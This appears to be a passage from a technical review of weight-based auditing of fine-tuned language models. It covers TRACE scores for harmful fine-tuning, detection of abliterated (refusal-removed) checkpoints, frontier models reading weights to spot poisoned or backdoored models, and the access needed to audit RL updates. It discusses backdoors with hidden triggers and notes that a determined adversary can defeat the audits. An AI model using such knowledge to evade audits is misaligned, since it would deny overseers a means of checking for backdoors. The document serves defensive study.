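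The high AUROCs do not show how many false alarms TRACE would raise in practice. Bao and colleagues report that the learning rate, training length and other settings can shift the scores without changing their order. The range of scores also differs between base models. An auditor who has only one model and does not know how its developer trained it cannot rely on the order of scores, and a threshold that works for one training recipe could be wrong for another.

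The score has some connection with behaviour. Bao and colleagues attacked 300 models with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Models with higher scores tended to produce such answers more often, with rank correlations from 0.72 for Mistral to 0.93 for Llama.

TRACE failed on the models with a trigger word, with an AUROC of 0.23. This is well below chance, meaning that TRACE usually scored the models with the trigger as less harmful than the ones without it. When Bao and colleagues added reference updates from models with the same kind of trigger, the average AUROC rose to 0.72, though it was 0.99 for Qwen and only 0.56 for OLMo. TRACE therefore needed examples of this kind of change to detect it, and even then its detection was only partly successful.

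The method is not limited to low-rank updates. References trained with LoRA could be used to rank fully fine-tuned models by their share of harmful training examples, and fully fine-tuned references could be used to rank LoRA models. This worked even though, in three of the four model families, the direction that separates harmful from harmless training in LoRA models had a cosine similarity of at most 0.006 with the corresponding direction in fully fine-tuned models. Directions that look unrelated by cosine similarity can therefore still share enough to rank models. However, all of TRACE's tests used SFT, and Bao and colleagues leave RL to future work.

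### Detecting the removal of refusals

Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse, and people often publish open-weight models modified in this way. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) tests whether a platform could detect this change before hosting a model. The auditor needs the candidate model, a trusted reference model and a set of harmful and harmless prompts. Unlike TRACE, this audit requires running both models.

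One of its two signals comes from activations. On the reference model, the auditor finds the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in the middle layers, and measures the gap between the two groups along it. The signal is the candidate's gap divided by the reference's:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{gap in candidate}}{\text{gap in reference}}$$

The ratio is near 1 if the candidate still separates the two kinds of prompt as the reference does, and it falls towards 0 as refusal disappears.

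The other signal comes from the update. For selected matrices in the same layers, the auditor calculates the share of the update's energy in its strongest direction and averages the results:

$$E_1 = \text{average of } \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

For a single matrix, this is 1 divided by the stable rank. A direct edit that removes one direction gives a value close to 1.

Each signal compensates for a weakness in the other. The activation ratio can miss models in which the editor removed refusal along several directions at once. The weight signal catches many of these models, but it also responds to harmless low-rank edits. Hurtado puts both signals on a common scale and adds them.

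The test set had 57 models without refusals and 37 harmless fine-tunes, merges and instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and versions of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek. The score combining activations and weights reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for activations alone and 0.90 for weights alone. At the best threshold for this set, it detected 53 of the 57 models without refusals and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. When Hurtado set the threshold using only the other model families, the audit detected 90% of the models without refusals and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

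Few models were available to test, so the 95% confidence interval for that false-alarm rate is wide, from 3% to 22%. The rate matters most when bad models are rare. If a platform received 10,000 models and 100 of them had had their refusals removed, an audit with the measured rates would flag 90 of those 100 and about 1,089 harmless models. Only about one flag in 13 would be correct. Hurtado therefore recommends reviewing flagged models rather than rejecting them because of the flag.

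Even 11% may be optimistic, because the harmless set contained no models edited to refuse more. Such edits can also have low rank, and an auditor cannot use the weight signal to tell them from edits that remove refusals.

The audit depends on the reference model, but it can still work if the auditor chooses the wrong one by mistake. In one case, comparing an edited model with its pretrained ancestor instead of its true starting point lowered the weight signal from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still enough for detection. But the auditor must be able to trust that the reference is sound, and Hurtado argues that this trust has to come from the publisher, for example through a signed fingerprint of the file, not from whoever uploads the candidate model. Hurtado also shows that a determined adversary can defeat the audit, so passing it does not prove that a model is safe.

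It is unclear how the weight signal would behave on an RL update. In Cai and colleagues' DAPO run, the strongest direction held only about 4% of the energy, compared with close to 100% for a direct edit. But Hurtado found that the signal stayed high in six Qwen models fully fine-tuned with SFT or DPO, even as they stopped refusing. A threshold based on direct edits would need testing again before anyone applied it to RL.

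### Reading weights without reference updates

Reference updates help only with changes that somebody anticipated. Frontier language models might offer a more general approach, because they can inspect another model's weights for anything odd. At the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues tested this in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They gave Astra the weights as plain text and did not let it run code.

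In one test, Astra saw two language models with 190 million weights each and learned that one was poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Other tests used pairs of adapters (small trained additions) for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

| Which one is bad? | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
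| Adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 |

Guessing would be right half the time, and would get at least 7 out of 10 correct about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence of any ability. If the trials were independent, guessing would get at least 23 out of 32 correct only about 1% of the time. But those 32 trials used just two harmful and two harmless adapters, so Astra may have learned to tell these four apart without having a general skill.

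The model poisoned throughout had trained separately from its clean partner, so their weights differed a great deal. The other poisoned model was the clean one plus a little extra training, and the small differences were spread over all the weights. Goworek and colleagues think this is why it was harder to identify. Their explanation is relevant to RL because an RL stage is also a relatively small change to an existing model.

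Astra did not find the keyword or correctly describe the harmful behaviour in any of these tests. In the easiest case, it noticed that certain rare tokens had trained embeddings in only one of the models and took those tokens for the trigger. The embeddings had probably been trained because the gibberish contained those tokens. In the model with extra training, Astra pointed to unusual weights for ending a text and wrongly concluded that the model would stop early.

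Every test also included one bad model among the two candidates, which real auditors can't assume. Because Astra had to pick one of the two, the tests can't measure how often it would flag a sound model as bad.

Language models may detect more when they have better tools. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M was sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user). It failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights, but succeeded for all three pairs when it could also inspect how the models' attention responded to prompts. In Kundu's replication, Claude used the weights and a Python session and picked the sycophantic version in 6 of 6 attempts, though it knew which behaviour to look for. Those six attempts covered three pairs of models, and guessing once per pair would give three correct answers one time in eight, so the result could plausibly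 be luck.

Researchers can also train a language model to read weights. *Weight Oracles (2026)* asks such a model questions about a network, such as how large certain attention weights are and whether some inputs have a shortcut to the output, and adds up the answers into a score. A clean network scored −55.5 and a network with a backdoor scored +93.5. The examples also include a backdoor that "barely perturbed the weights", so questions about unusually large weights would detect little.

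### Checking a network against written rules

An auditor who knows exactly what a network should do has a much better chance of finding unwanted behaviour. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) studied this situation using small networks, most with only 433 parameters, that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Four written rules determine which requests a specialist must review. The researchers planted flaws in some networks through the training data, then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the rules and the weights but no tools.

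Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It succeeded on all 12 networks that ignored a rule and all 3 that applied a wrong threshold, but on only 1 of the 3 with a hidden trigger. It then repaired all 16 of those networks, typically by changing three parameters. Some repairs used such large weights that they failed in 16-bit arithmetic, so an edited network needs testing in the number format it will run in.

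Claude did worse with sound networks. It cleared only two of five without being forced to answer. It judged a third sound only after running out of time, and called that answer tentative. It raised a false alarm on the fourth and proposed an edit that broke 2,018 correct decisions. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. A safety filter interrupted several of these audits, which may have made the results worse. But auditors cannot use the method to certify networks unless they can reliably recognise sound ones.

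Simpler methods detected the flaws at least as well. A network that ignores a rule tends to have small weights on that rule's inputs, and a one-line statistic identified every such network. Another method ran all 21 networks in the main test on about 400,000 requests and compared their decisions with the rules. This took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. Unlike these methods, Claude did not need to be told which kind of flaw to expect, and it could write a small repair.

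No written specification covers everything a general language model should do, which rules out the most effective of these tests. Such a model also has millions of times as many weights. Nusrat and Nusrat cite theoretical work showing that a network can contain a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection of its weights can reveal. Passing a weight audit therefore cannot prove that a model has no trigger.

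### How little of this evidence concerns RL

None of these audits tests whether an auditor can recognise what RL on sampled answers taught a language model.

| Audit | How the tested models acquired the change | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | SFT | Does it resemble training on harmful compliance? |
| Refusal removal | mostly direct edits | Has someone removed the refusals? |
| Goworek and colleagues | poisoned pretraining, extra training and adapters | Which of two models is bad? |
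| Nusrat and Nusrat | supervised training of tiny networks | Does the network follow the rules? |

One part of the work on reading weights involves RL. Takehi and colleagues, Kundu, and Goworek and colleagues all asked language models to name the game that a small network had learned through RL. In the tests by Goworek and colleagues, Astra and Claude identified all four original games in every attempt. But these networks had learned from scratch, so the auditor read a complete policy rather than the difference between two models.

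In the game tests, the networks' inputs were grids, so the first layer's weights formed a rough map of where objects appeared. On new games, Astra described these maps well but mostly missed the rules. For example, it recognised Whac-A-Mole from the layout of the holes but wrongly inferred that the player collected a mole by stepping on it, rather than by using a separate action. This weakness matters for auditing because unwanted behaviour from RL is likely to lie in what a model does in a given situation, which Astra was worst at identifying.

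Kundu found a related limitation in Claude, which could recognise structures such as known attention circuits but often guessed when asked what data a network had been trained on. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts with language models, although some of the models had been trained on Python or on Japanese in Latin letters. An auditor who wants to know what an RL run rewarded would face much the same problem.

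### Why a small update can be harder to audit

A small update gives the auditor less to search through, and tools made for the base model usually still work. An auditor with good reference updates may be able to detect even a small harmful component. TRACE reached an average AUROC of 0.995 when 5% of the training examples were harmful.

But the smaller the update, the closer it is in size to rounding error, as the bf16 files of OLMo 2's RL stage showed. A simple calculation suggests that rounding error hinders discovering an unknown change much more than recognising a known one. Suppose that rounding adds an independent error of typical size τ to each weight of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, and that RL adds a rank-one pattern sD, where D has norm 1 and s is the pattern's strength.

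An auditor who already knows D can measure how much of it the update contains:

$$\langle \Delta W,\, D\rangle = s + \text{an error of about } \tau$$

Most of the rounding errors cancel in this sum, so a pattern with a strength of 5τ is easy to detect. An auditor who does not know D has to look for directions that stand out. Noise alone has a largest singular value of about

$$\tau\,(\sqrt{4096}+\sqrt{4096}) = 128\tau$$

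and a rank-one pattern begins to rise above it only when its strength exceeds about 64τ. In this example, an unknown pattern has to be more than ten times as strong as a known one before the auditor can see it. Methods that run the model can do better than a search of the weights, since they also use information about its inputs.

Rounding errors are not fully independent in practice, and random differences between training runs add more noise. In the GRPO test by Chen, Le and colleagues, the differences between repeated runs were as large as the distance from the base model. More precise weights would not solve this problem, because fp32 files also record these random differences more precisely.

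Even when an update is small, an audit can also miss unwanted behaviour by testing for the wrong thing. Thorough tests for harmful compliance reveal little about a hidden trigger, and a hidden trigger barely changes the KL divergence averaged over ordinary prompts.

### The access an audit of RL needs

An outsider who downloads an open-weight model usually gets one set of bf16 weights, but needs much more than that to audit what RL did to the model.

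| Needed | Reason |
|---|---|
| The checkpoints from immediately before and after the RL stage | To isolate the RL update from earlier and later training |
| Signed fingerprints of both files | To make sure that the comparison uses the right base |
| The fp32 master weights at both points, if the developer kept them | To see movement that bf16 rounding hides |
| Several runs with the same settings but different random seeds | To separate consistent effects from chance |
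| Control runs with the suspected reward changed or removed | To connect a difference with that reward |
| Models that acquired known unwanted behaviours through RL from the same base | To measure misses |
| Models that had ordinary RL from the same base | To measure false alarms |
| The prompts, the reward program and the logged answers | To choose which behaviours to look for |

It is easy to compare a model with the wrong base checkpoint, as happened with the mismatched SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B. A developer can prevent this with little effort by saving the checkpoints and publishing their fingerprints when training ends. Nobody can recover the master weights if the developer deletes them, so an auditor has to ask before the run for them to be kept.

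The control runs take the most compute. TRACE needed at least four reference models in each of its three groups, but each trained for only about 100 steps on a few dozen examples. Doing the same for a large RL run would mean repeating that run, or a shortened version of it, many times. Developers could make this practical by testing audits on smaller models first, though a threshold that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

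Permission to query a model or run its final weights covers only a small part of this list. An agreement meant to support audits of RL would have to explicitly include access to the pre-RL checkpoint and the master weights. It would also have to specify who pays for the control runs, since outside evaluators rarely have enough computing power to repeat a frontier developer's training.
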